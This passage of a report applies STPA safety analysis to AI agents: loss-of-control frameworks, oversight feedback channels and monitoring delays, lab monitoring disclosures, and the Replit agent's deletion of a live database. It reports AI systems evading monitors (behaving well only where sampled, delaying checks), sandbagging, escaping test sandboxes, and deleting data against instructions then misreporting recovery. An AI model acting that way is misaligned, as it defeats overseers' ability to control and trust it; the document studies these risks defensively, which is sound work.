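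Test results may not carry over to real use either. Yue's small test inbox had apparently never caused the conversation to be compacted, so the successful test gave no evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction. One hazard Carlucci and colleagues identify is that someone gives an AI system a problem beyond its validated operational profile, meaning the tasks and conditions for which it has been shown to work. They would require the company to define and enforce the boundaries of that profile. In Yue's case, the profile would have needed a limit on conversation length, which is easy to overlook because the task itself had not changed.

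Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft these scenarios and have not confirmed that any of them occurs in practice. So an overseer can use the list to decide what to check, but not to estimate how common each error is.

### Prompts for finding causes of lost control

Barrett and colleagues, of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, organised causes like these into a framework. They wanted to give researchers a common structure for discussing loss of control, a term that covers everything from an AI system breaking out of a laboratory to society slowly becoming dependent on AI. They also wanted to help people responsible for a particular system find its weak points.

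The framework uses a simple control loop in which a human controller oversees a process that contains an AI system. It covers only the operating phase and leaves out more complex arrangements, such as automated controllers and interacting agents. "Process model" therefore means the human's picture of the AI system. Someone investigating why an email agent misjudged an inbox would get little from the framework beyond the one-sentence definition quoted earlier, because that agent is also a controller.

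The framework's main product is a table for the fourth step of STPA. Each row traces an unmet safety constraint and a control action back to the type of loss scenario, the causal factor, and the AI characteristic behind it. Read in the other direction, the table shows which parts of a control loop a characteristic such as deception can affect, which the researchers expect to help people who work on AI governance. The accompanying text covers each part of the loop in turn.

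| Part of the loop | Characteristics of AI | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The human's control algorithm | Develops faster than regulation; people depend on it; works faster and knows more than the controller | Safety constraints are missing; they are inadequate or outdated; people are unwilling to act; people relax a control too early; the controller is too slow |
| The human's process model | Goals, abilities, past behaviour or awareness of its situation that the controller misunderstands; updates; changed conditions; deception | The rewarded goal differs from the intended one; training produced some other goal; the AI behaves well only under test; the controller underestimates its ability; the controller overestimates it; conditions have shifted |
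| The controlled process | Acts on its own; deceives; adopts goals as means to other goals; changes over time; models its controller | The AI ignores a command because it understands the objective better; it serves only some objectives; it ranks them differently; it has goals of its own |
| Actuator and sensor | Hard to interpret; acts on its own | The AI manipulates authentication and treats its real controller as an impostor |

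The process-model prompts explain how an overseer can run tests and still be wrong. Suppose a developer wants an agent to write working code but rewards it for passing tests, a mismatch called outer misalignment. If an agent with either goal would get the same evaluation results, the overseer will conclude that the agent pursues the intended one. In inner misalignment, the reward may be right, but training produces a model that pursues something else, and the difference does not appear until the model is in use. Conventional software can also have a bad specification or a bad implementation of a good one, but an engineer can read both the specification and the code.

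More testing will not always correct what the overseer believes about the system. An AI system that behaves well because it recognises a test will pass further tests of the same kind, and each pass will make the overseer more confident. A system may also underperform deliberately, so that the company designs its safeguards for a weaker model. When people overestimate a system's abilities, they rely on it for work it cannot do.

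The control-algorithm prompts include cases where a human controller knows what to do but doesn't do it. An organisation may keep a faulty system running because its revenue or essential services depend on it. It may also take a period without accidents as proof that a safeguard was unnecessary, when it had only been lucky. If the AI system acts too fast for a person to react, the human controller has to predict what it will do, and is likely to predict badly.

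Barrett and colleagues draw on Leveson to explain how control degrades gradually. A control system can become inadequate long before anything goes wrong, as people grow complacent and their mental models fall behind a process that has changed. These weaknesses accumulate until an event exposes several at once. An organisation that then addresses only the triggering event leaves the other weaknesses in place. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular performance audits and a safety review whenever the system changes. Both can produce warning signs before control is lost, and their absence is also a warning sign.

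### The chat-monitoring demonstration

The researchers tried the framework on a hypothetical national intelligence agency that has legal access to the chat groups of suspected terrorists. An AI agent reads the conversations and flags planned bombings to a human intelligence officer. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat.

The controllers are the people who oversee the monitoring. They sample flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent, add or exclude terms that trigger a flag, or have people screen the flagged conversations again. The researchers identified four unsafe control actions: the controllers might fail to correct or withdraw an inadequate agent, do so too late, update an agent that doesn't need it, or put a withdrawn agent back into use because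 they wrongly think it is safe.

From these, the researchers developed 13 loss scenarios: five about the controller, one about the actuator, six about the controlled process and one about the sensor. In the actuator scenario, approval and testing delay an update while the suspects adopt new coded language. In one controlled-process scenario, training has led the agent to value privacy so highly that it does not flag conversations if that would identify the people involved.

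In another scenario, the agent discovers patterns that predict bombings better than the controllers' chosen terms, and starts using those patterns instead. The controllers notice unflagged conversations that contain the terms and order the agent to go back to using them, which makes it more likely to miss a threat. Their process model did not include the possibility that the agent had found a better method. But an agent that had become worse at its job would also leave such conversations unflagged, so the controllers would need to check its flags against known threats to tell which had happened.

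In the sensor scenario, the agent knows how the controllers choose their samples and behaves well only in conversations it expects them to check. This suggests a specific remedy, keeping the sampling method from the agent. Other scenarios are less useful to a designer because they end with a general trait such as "agency" or "deception". By Leveson and Thomas's standard, the analyst would still need to explain what in the system lets that trait cause harm.

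Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, and many of its generic rows fitted the case. However, they had written the framework themselves and were applying it to an imaginary agency. They did not compare it with frameworks built on other methods, and they call their table preliminary and incomplete. The demonstration therefore shows that the prompts can generate plausible scenarios, but not whether they would help an analyst find more scenarios than ordinary STPA would.

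### Whether "belief" is a useful description

STPA analysts apply the word "belief" even to simple programs, so it implies nothing about consciousness. For an agent, they use it to identify what the agent needs to know and how that information could be missing. Analysts cannot read an agent's beliefs directly, but they cannot read a pilot's mental model either, and STPA has long included pilots. Barrett and colleagues similarly describe both people and AI systems as "grown", hard to see into, and capable of deception. They add that AI systems may differ in kind from people in their speed and in the scale at which they could deceive.

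The objection to the word "belief" is that it can hide what the analyst doesn't know. Suppose an agent deletes a message without its owner's approval. The agent may have thought the deletion was approved, in which case it needs better information. Or it may have registered that approval was missing but given more weight to finishing the task, in which case it needs different training or an enforced limit. The deletion looks the same either way. An engineer could check the relevant variable in a flight computer, but an analyst can invent a belief to explain almost anything an agent has done, and the explanation will seem complete. Asking the agent doesn't establish which explanation is right, because its answer is more output from the same model and may not reflect what caused the deletion.

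An analyst can partly establish the cause by experiment. If the harness has saved the full text, the analyst can restart the agent many times from the point just before the deletion, with the owner's instruction present in half the runs and absent in the other half. If the agent deletes the message only when the instruction is absent, the missing text is the likely cause, whatever the agent "believed". This test is impossible with a human operator such as a pilot. It requires the same model version and the same rules, so the unlogged calls and changing rules in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* matter for investigating agents in general.

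Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. One technique is to train a probe, a small program that detects whether the model's internal activity represents a particular piece of information. A reliable probe for "the owner has approved this message" would make an agent a little more like a flight computer, although the model might hold the information without using it to choose the action. Barrett and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability and tests for deception more suitable for development than for operation, so in their framework the overseers of a running system have to rely mainly on its behaviour.

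Overseers can sometimes also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. At Carlucci and colleagues' generic company, AI monitors have access to this text. The company also checks for encoded reasoning, which a reader could not understand from the words alone, so it does not assume the text plainly shows how the model reached its decision. In STPA, a probe or a chain of thought would count as a sensor, and the analyst would have to ask how it could give a wrong reading.

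The wording of a loss scenario should reflect these limits. An analyst can check "the instruction to wait was no longer in the context window" against a log, but "the agent believed it had permission" is a hypothesis that still needs a test.

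## Feedback to the overseers and how fast they can act

An overseer can correct a wrong process model only through feedback, so the analyst checks what information reaches the overseer and whether it arrives in time to prevent harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

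### Six channels

Overseers of a coding agent have six main channels of feedback.

| Channel | What it measures | Who or what filters it | Missing or late | Stale or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Actions the harness carried out | Engineers who choose what to record; search tools | The log omits an action, or nobody reads it until something breaks | A command appears as sent although it had no effect |
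| Automated monitors | How closely activity resembles behaviour on the monitor's list | Usually a second AI model | The session is outside coverage, or the check starts after it ends | The monitor still fits the previous model, or flags harmless work |
| The agent's own reports | The agent's account of its work | The agent | The report omits an obstacle, or comes only at the end | A file has changed since, or the account is wrong |
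| Written reasoning | Text the model produces before it acts | Usually an AI monitor | The model does not write out the step that matters | The text does not reflect how the model decided |
| Code review | Whether a change looks correct and safe | Automated tests and an AI reviewer, then a person | The change bypasses review, or the agent has already run the code | The reviewer sees an old version, or trusts a wrong explanation |
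| User complaints | Harm that a user noticed and reported | Support staff, or AI models that search conversations | Users notice nothing, or complain after the harm | The complaint concerns a replaced version, or blames the wrong cause |

Logs are the hardest of these for a model to distort, because the harness writes them, but overseers can easily leave them unread. Carlucci and colleagues describe a scenario where information about the system exists but is missing from the overseer's usual view. For example, an engineer may not notice that an agent can still write to a database it finished using last week, because the permission appears only on a settings page.

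A busy user may read only the agent's own report, although it comes from the system under supervision. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether the company's models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stopped them from completing a task. Good results give some reason to trust the reports, but OpenAI also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. An overseer can check an agent's claim that "all tests pass" against the log of the test run.

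An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's later *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models had difficulty controlling the text, which the company found reassuring because such models would struggle to keep a plan out of it. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a September 2026 statement in which OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, had become harder to monitor in this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

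The loss matters most where no other channel would reveal the problem. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. An analyst should therefore mark every hazard that only the written reasoning would expose and look for a second source of evidence. For sensitive workloads, for example, OpenAI compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026).

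An agent can influence the human judgement in code review without any intent to deceive. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with the code. Someone who reads the explanation first tends to confirm the stated purpose instead of assessing the code independently, even with plenty of time. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. The monitor's risk score could prompt a closer look, but it may arrive only after the reviewer has approved the change.

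Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, and then check whether ChatGPT did something that might explain it. This can find people who never complained, but only after the conversation. At the generic company Carlucci and colleagues describe, employees can report worrying behaviour through an internal chat or anonymously. The public documents describe no way of reporting back to them, so they may never learn whether anyone acted.

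### When only software has filtered the feedback

In hazard H-3, one of eight that Carlucci and colleagues identify, only automated components filter critical feedback and monitoring data before a human controller receives them. They link this hazard to the loss of proprietary information, ethical and policy standards, reputation, legal compliance, and human control over the company's systems.

The hazard exists even if every filter works as designed. At the generic company, one AI model flags sessions, a second filters them, and a small team reads only the tens of cases a week that remain. At Anthropic, the figure was roughly thirty summaries a week. If the first model flagged 1,000 sessions and the second passed on thirty, the team would see 3% of the flagged sessions. It would have no direct evidence of how many of the other 970 were real problems, and a quiet week could mean the agents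 had behaved well or the filter had discarded the wrong cases.

Using similar models for the agent and the filter makes this worse. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may miss the same mistakes that the agent misses.

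Carlucci and colleagues derive three constraints from H-3:

- Human controllers must have access to critical data that automated components have not exclusively filtered or interpreted.
- If only automated components have filtered the data, the system must detect this and give the humans the source data.
- If losses follow, the company must find the decisions people made from the filtered data, reassess them against the source, and reverse those they would not have made with full information.

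People cannot read everything a fleet of coding agents produces, but they can read a random sample of what the filters discarded. OpenAI does something similar between its automated stages. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screening to the next stage anyway. This can reveal what the first stage missed, but the next stage is another AI model, so the sampling alone does not give a person unfiltered data.

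Human sampling also tends to miss rare events. If one discarded session in 1,000 is serious, a random sample of thirty has only about a 3% chance of including one. The company has to plant serious cases to find out whether the filter would catch them. Carlucci and colleagues assume that their generic company does this by giving an agent a harmful task, such as sabotaging a code change, and checking whether the monitors detect it.

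### When the agent is faster than its overseers

Hazard H-6 occurs when an agent works faster than the oversight pipeline can detect a problem and intervene. The hazard exists even if the agent does nothing wrong, because the company could no longer stop it in time if it did something wrong. Carlucci and colleagues link H-6 to the loss of proprietary information, reputation, revenue, legal compliance and control over the codebase.

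Their constraint requires the delay in detection and intervention to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. An analyst can apply it more easily with times on both sides:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time to irreversible harm**

Each of the four times starts either at the unsafe action or when the previous one ends. Detection ends when an alert reaches someone who can intervene, and the decision ends when that person issues a command. The command has taken effect when the agent and any programs it started can no longer do the damage. An organisation can measure the delay between the command and its effect by timing the stand-down drill that Homeland Security Newswire recommends.

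In Carlucci and colleagues' scenario, human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction finishes. Suppose the agent continues with other work after the interaction, taking one action every ten seconds. It would take 180 actions in the 30 minutes before the alert. If the overseer then needs 15 minutes to decide, the total would reach 270. Another five minutes to end the processes and revoke credentials would bring it to 300.

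The delay can be much longer if the unsafe action comes early in a long session. If it comes at the start of a two-hour session and monitoring begins only when the session ends, the agent takes 720 actions during the session and 180 more before the alert, so it has taken 900 before anyone starts to decide how to respond.

The overseers are fast enough if they can act before the harm becomes irreversible, however many actions the agent has taken. An agent that copies a confidential file to a public website may cause irreversible harm with one action, so any later review would be too late. If an agent introduces a flaw into code that the company will not release until next week, 50 minutes is fast enough. The company can also give the overseers more time, which increases the right-hand side of the inequality. If deleted records stay recoverable for seven days, for example, the overseers have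 seven days to notice the deletion.

Carlucci and colleagues describe the corresponding unsafe control action as the oversight function stopping an agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. One cause is that the alert waits in a queue. Another is that the overseer knows what to do but the organisation's procedure takes too long. A third is that the kill command may work promptly, but only after automated systems have picked up the harmful code. A faster monitor would address only the first cause. Addressing the second would require authority to stop an agent without further approval, and addressing the third would require a delay before new code spreads to other systems.

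### What laboratories said about timing and coverage

Carlucci and colleagues report that the 30-minute delay comes from a March 2026 post in which OpenAI also put its monitoring coverage at about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found that about 10% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Both figures could be right because they cover different periods, but a company's coverage in March is weak evidence of its coverage in June.

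The testers also found that an agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by not returning control to the user, so the agent's own behaviour determined when a check began. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes an expanded system. An AI reviewer checks internal Codex traffic and the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) of OpenAI's most advanced models. It does so at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking these activities at least every 30 minutes. A fixed interval would stop long turns from delaying checks, but an agent acting every ten seconds could still take up to 180 actions between them.

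A monitor can cover an agent's activity without a person responding to its alerts. Diario TI reports that, outside the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI's alerts to human responders work only during office hours, and that the company has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. If office hours run from nine to six, an alert at 6 pm on Friday waits until 9 am on Monday, 63 hours later. In that time, an agent acting every ten seconds would take nearly 23,000 actions.

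OpenAI responded much faster in its best-documented success. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

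OpenAI also replayed activity from a July incident in which its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the original break-in, which would have left ample time to decide and act. However, Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay, and that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluations where the incident began.

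Anthropic's August report describes automated review that happens after the fact and uses monitors weaker than the models they watch. Diario TI says the company claims to monitor most high-risk internal use but gives no percentages. The company samples only 0.2% of some traffic, including the cybersecurity tests in which its models accessed real systems without authorisation. METR reviewed the report in October and concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not the safeguards. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose testing such claims by having independent evaluators work inside the developer and check, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use.

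### Slowing, holding or asking first

If overseers are too slow, Carlucci and colleagues propose that the system throttle the agent or buffer its outputs until oversight catches up. If losses have already occurred, they propose that the company halt the agent, audit everything it did during the gap in oversight, repair the damage, and change the design before restarting.

Throttling the agent in the example to one action a minute would cut the number of actions it takes before the overseer's decision from 270 to 45. But its harmless work would take six times as long, and the first of the 45 could still be irreversible.

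With buffering, the agent works at full speed on a copy, and its changes take effect only after a check. This suits code and draft emails, because they cannot cause harm until someone releases them. It works less well on a live service, where the agent may need the real result of one step to choose the next. A long buffer also gives the reviewer a large batch to check, and if an early change is wrong, the agent may have to redo everything that depends on it.

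When an overseer must approve an irreversible step before the agent takes it, the overseer's speed affects only how long the agent waits. If three of the 270 actions are irreversible, the overseer makes three decisions and the other 267 go ahead without approval. The designers must know which three they are, and software rules must block the agent from taking them until the overseer approves. This is the best protection against a single disastrous command, but it does little about many small changes that are harmful only together, which still need buffering or a limit on speed.

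### False alarms and harmful interventions

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 weekly sessions are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise about 109 alerts, and only nine will be real. If the team has time to read only thirty, chosen at random, it will see two or three of the real ones on average. A second AI filter can reduce the number of alerts people have to read, but if they see only what it passes on, the company has created H-3.

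Requests for approval can also overwhelm people. Carlucci and colleagues describe developers who approve actions without reading them, because the agent is fast and judging each action seems to take more effort than the risk warrants. This reflex can appear in a single busy afternoon, though review can also deteriorate slowly over months. The approval step then adds delay but no longer checks anything, so it makes sense to keep it for the few actions that justify someone's full attention.

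Interventions can also do harm, so STPA analysts examine them the same way they examine the agent's actions. Carlucci and colleagues list ending an agent that is working normally as an unsafe control action. The stopped agent may still hold a lock that keeps other programs from using a shared resource. An agent that loses a permission it needs may find a workaround that introduces a vulnerability. A hurried correction may add defects to the code.

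A false alarm that stops a legitimate job may make engineers slower to comply next time and overseers more hesitant to issue the command. After a serious miss, overseers may instead stop agents on very little evidence. A pause that preserves the agent's work is often a better first response than a kill command, provided the harness can enforce it. Overseers can easily undo a pause, so they can order one on weaker evidence and decide sooner.

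## A worked analysis of a coding agent with database access

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's live database. The case involves one agent, one user and one application, so it is small enough to analyze with all four steps of STPA. In this illustrative analysis, the facts of the incident come from the people involved, but the losses, hazards, scenarios and requirements are hypothetical, and neither Replit nor its customer helped develop them.

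### The Replit incident

Replit runs an online service where people describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes the code and manages the database. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent acknowledged ignoring an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

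Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days later in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. He confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted data from "the production database", and wrote that this should never be possible. Programmers test changes in a development database, while customers depend on the production database.

Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent at first told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway and posted that the rollback had worked.

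The deletion is the best-established fact because Masad confirmed it. The evidence for the instructions given to the agent is Lemkin's account and screenshots. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent saying it "panicked instead of thinking", but an agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

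Suppose the company that owns the application wants to prevent two losses:

- L-A: The company permanently loses records about its customers.
- L-B: Customers cannot use the application.

Two hazards could lead to these losses.

| Hazard | Constraint to prevent it | Constraint if it occurs anyway |
|---|---|---|
| H-A: The live database lacks valid records or holds wrong ones [L-A, L-B] | The live database must hold every valid record, and only approved changes may alter it | The company must detect missing or wrong records and restore them while a good copy still exists |
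| H-B: The live application cannot read or save the records it needs [L-A, L-B] | The live application must be able to read and save records whenever customers are using it | The company must detect the interruption and restore access before customers lose work |

Lemkin's database was in state H-A from the deletion until he recovered the data. Because a good copy still existed, the hazard did not become the permanent loss L-A.

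The control structure has three controllers. The user instructs the agent, approves its commands, and grants or revokes its write access to the database. The agent sends commands to the database. The platform (Replit's harness and hosting service) determines which commands reach which database.

### Unsafe ways to delete data

The third step takes each control action in turn. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which one can be unsafe:

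1. The controller does not provide the control action when it is needed.
2. The controller provides it when it leads to a hazard.
3. The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

They describe these four types as provably complete. An analyst may still find several unsafe control actions of one type and none of another.

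Each entry has five parts: the source (the controller), the type, the control action, the context that makes it unsafe, and a link to at least one hazard. The entries below cover the agent's command to delete or overwrite live data.

| | Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-1 | Agent | Does not provide | Delete or overwrite live data | when the user has approved the correction of wrong prices | H-A |
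| D-2 | Agent | Provides | Delete or overwrite live data | during a code freeze, when the user has not approved the command | H-A, H-B |
| D-3 | Agent | Provides too early | Delete or overwrite live data | before it has copied the affected records to their new table | H-A |
| D-4 | Agent | Stops too soon | Delete or overwrite live data | when it has replaced only some of the records in an approved update | H-A |
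| D-5 | Agent | Continues too long | Delete or overwrite live data | after it has removed the last record that the user approved for deletion | H-A |

D-2 describes the Replit incident. D-1 shows why the company cannot solve the problem by forbidding the agent to write to the database at all, unless someone else makes the corrections. D-4 and D-5 are of the fourth type, which does not apply to a command that finishes at once. They apply here because a command that changes millions of records can run for an hour.

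A deletion command also has parameters, such as which records it covers, and Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider whether a parameter could be insufficient, excessive or in the wrong direction. An excessive deletion would remove every customer when the user had approved removing only one. An overwrite in the wrong direction would copy the development database over the live one when the user had asked for the reverse. Both are more entries of the second type.

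A common mistake is to write the result in place of the context, as in "the agent deletes live data, causing a loss of records". A designer cannot tell from that sentence when to prevent the deletion. With the context included, the analyst can reverse D-2 into the constraint that the agent must not delete or overwrite live data during a code freeze unless the user has approved the command.

### Unsafe ways to revoke write access

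The user can also make the system unsafe, including by taking a precaution at the wrong time.

| | Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | User | Does not provide | Revoke write access | when a code freeze has begun and the agent can still write to the live database | H-A |
| R-2 | User | Provides | Revoke write access | when the live application saves orders with the same credential as the agent | H-B |
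| R-3 | User | Provides too late | Revoke write access | more than TBD seconds after the agent has begun an unapproved deletion | H-A |
| R-4 | User | Provides too early | Revoke write access | when the agent has removed the old records in an approved update but has not written the new ones | H-A |
| R-5 | User | Stops too soon or continues too long | Revoke write access | Not applicable, because the command has no duration | – |

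Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" ("to be determined") where designers still have to choose a number. For R-3, that number depends on how quickly a deletion becomes irreversible.

R-5 follows the handbook's treatment of pilots who switch off a brake controller. Switching it off is a single command, so an analyst accounts for how long it stays off by examining when the pilots switch it on again. The corresponding command here is "restore write access", which the user could give too early, before the freeze has ended, or too late, when customers are already waiting for an approved correction.

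R-1 and R-2 conflict if the agent and the live application share a credential. A user who leaves it active during a freeze commits R-1, and a user who revokes it commits R-2. Being more careful would not help the user, so the platform must issue separate credentials that let the user stop the agent's writes without stopping customers' orders.

### Four classes of scenario

In the fourth step, the analyst asks how D-2 could happen. The handbook divides loss scenarios into those that explain an unsafe command and those in which the execution goes wrong. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas splits each group in two and supplies fixed wording, because practitioners had found the fourth step more ad hoc than the third. The analyst examines one part of the control loop at a time, assumes its input and output, and asks what could explain the difference between them.

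In class 1, the controller receives correct feedback but makes the wrong decision. In class 2, the feedback does not adequately show the real state. In class 3, the controller makes a correct decision, but a failure on the path to the process prevents it from being carried out. In class 4, the process itself does not respond as expected.

The wording of classes 3 and 4 depends on whether the controller should give the command. A user should revoke write access when a freeze begins. In class 3, the user does so but the command never takes effect at the database. In class 4, the database receives the command but continues to accept the agent's writes. D-2 is a command the agent should not give, so Thomas reverses the wording. In class 3, the agent does not give a command to delete live data, but the live database receives one anyway. In class 4, the database loses the data without receiving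 a deletion command.

| Class | Scenario for D-2 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong decision on correct feedback | The agent's context window contains the freeze and the approval rule, and the tool output identifies the database as live. The agent deletes the data anyway. | The platform must refuse to delete or overwrite live data during a freeze unless the user has approved that exact command. |
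| 2. Wrong decision on bad feedback | A freeze is in force, but the harness has dropped the instruction from the context window. | The platform must show the agent the freeze status and the identity of the database immediately before each write. |
| 3. Correct action not carried out | The agent sends a deletion to the development database, but a wrong connection setting directs it to the live one. | The platform must separate the databases so that no command from the development environment can reach live data. |
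| 4. Process does not respond as expected | The agent sends no deletion, but a clean-up job that someone stored in the database before the freeze removes records at midnight. | The platform must suspend stored jobs that delete or overwrite live data when a freeze begins. |

The analyst can write these requirements before knowing the detailed causes. Thomas recommends looking for such solutions early, then refining the scenarios if the team needs more detail. The team can refine them by asking people who know the system. Thomas reports that experts on a real project supplied causes for a class 1 scenario in under 15 minutes. Going through the parts of a generic controller is more rigorous. For the agent in class 1, this could produce the following possibilities.

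| Part of the controller | Why the agent might delete the data |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | An earlier request to get the application working still stands |
| Decision-making | The model gives more weight to finishing the task than to the freeze |
| Process model | The agent takes the freeze to cover code but not data |
| Interpretation of feedback | The agent takes an empty search result to mean that the table holds nothing of value |
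| Mode | The harness is in a mode that runs commands without asking the user |
| Other inputs | An error message recommends resetting the database |

These causes suggest different improvements, such as a clearer definition of the freeze or a different default mode. But an analyst may not be able to tell which cause applies to a learned model. The class 1 requirement is useful because it holds for all six causes.

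Thomas makes a similar point about the Mars Polar Lander. Its software lacked a requirement to prevent engine cutoff without an active landing indication, and a class 1 scenario makes that omission easy to see. The equivalent requirement for the database is to prevent deletion without an active approval.

The analyst refines class 1 scenarios only as far as the controller's boundary. If an error message recommended the reset, the analyst names the message in the class 1 scenario and explains in class 2 why the agent received it. A full scenario also connects several conditions. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list single factors, such as "wrong connection setting", which hides how factors combine. For example, a wrong setting is harmless if the credential cannot write to the live database.

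In an earlier presentation, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), Thomas says that eight years of trials in aviation, nuclear power, cars and software had found overlooked scenarios in every case. He lists as drawbacks that the method has more rules and takes longer to teach. Thomas is assessing a method he developed, and most of the trials he lists come from fields where engineers can inspect the controller's logic.

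### The requirements and Replit's changes

Masad's statement shows that an agent working in development could delete live data, but not whether the agent chose the live database or a command meant for the development database ended up there. Choosing the live database would be class 1 or 2, and a misdirected command would be class 3. The screenshots in which the agent acknowledged the directive slightly favour class 1, since the model could evidently refer to it by then. But Lemkin's complaints might have put the directive back into the conversation.

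Replit's main change, which did not depend on the answer, was to separate development and production databases automatically. Within two days, Masad wrote that the rollout had started. This separation is the class 3 requirement, and it also blocks class 1 and class 2 deletions by an agent confined to development, whatever the agent decides. It doesn't protect a live database that someone has deliberately given an agent permission to change, for example to correct prices.

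Fortune also reports that Replit was developing a "planning-only" mode that lets users work with the AI without risk to live code. This partly meets the class 1 requirement because it removes the agent's ability to make changes. The user still has to select the mode, so the analyst should add an unsafe control action in which the user does not select it when a freeze begins. The mode also prevents the user from approving one necessary change during the freeze, which the class 1 requirement allows.

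The third change, better rollback, helps the company recover from H-A but does not prevent it. None of the three changes matches the requirements for class 2 or class 4. Separate databases make the class 2 requirement less urgent in development, but they do not affect a clean-up job already stored in the live database.

After the deletion, the agent also gave Lemkin false information about recovery. The analysis of D-2 would miss this problem, but an analyst would find it under another control action, "restore the database". The unsafe control action is that the user does not restore the database when a usable backup exists, and the class 2 scenario is that the user relies on the agent's report that no backup exists. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, but also reports Masad's statement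 that Replit had backups. The platform should therefore show users the available backups directly.

A rollback can have side effects too. Replit's rollback function covers edits by the user and the AI, database changes, and the AI's conversation context, according to a description quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. A user who restores the data might therefore discard legitimate work, along with the conversation that could help explain the deletion. The platform could avoid this by restoring the database separately and keeping the conversation in a log.

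### Results for a coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied the same steps to the coding agent at their generic AI company. Their table lists 22 unsafe control actions, most of which belong to the agent's overseers.

| Controller | Not provided | Provided | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Safety and security oversight | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
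| Coding agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 22 |

The empty column is reasonable for ending an instance, which is a single command. It is less convincing for running shell commands and for replacing the agent's outputs with those of a trusted model. A shell command can run for hours, and an agent could stop it halfway through an update. Oversight could stop replacing the outputs before anyone has corrected the original problem.

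The researchers then used an AI model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios across Thomas's four classes, or roughly 11 for each unsafe control action. They found these too detailed for such a simple control structure, so they used a separate instance of the model to group similar scenarios into more general archetypes. The text gives the number of archetypes as about 30, but the table lists 35: ten in class 1, nine in class 2, seven in class 3 and nine in class 4. Many of them describe ordinary problems that could also affect the database.

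*Procedural delay* (class 1) would occur if a user saw the deletion begin but needed a manager's permission to revoke the agent's access. The records would be gone by the time the manager replied. The company could let any user revoke access first and justify it later.

*Scope misinterpretation* (class 1) means that the controller interprets its task more broadly or narrowly than intended. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the customer table" may want consistent spelling, but the agent removes customers who have not logged in for a year. The agent has correct feedback about the table but misunderstands its task, so it would help to agree on a list of affected records before the agent starts.

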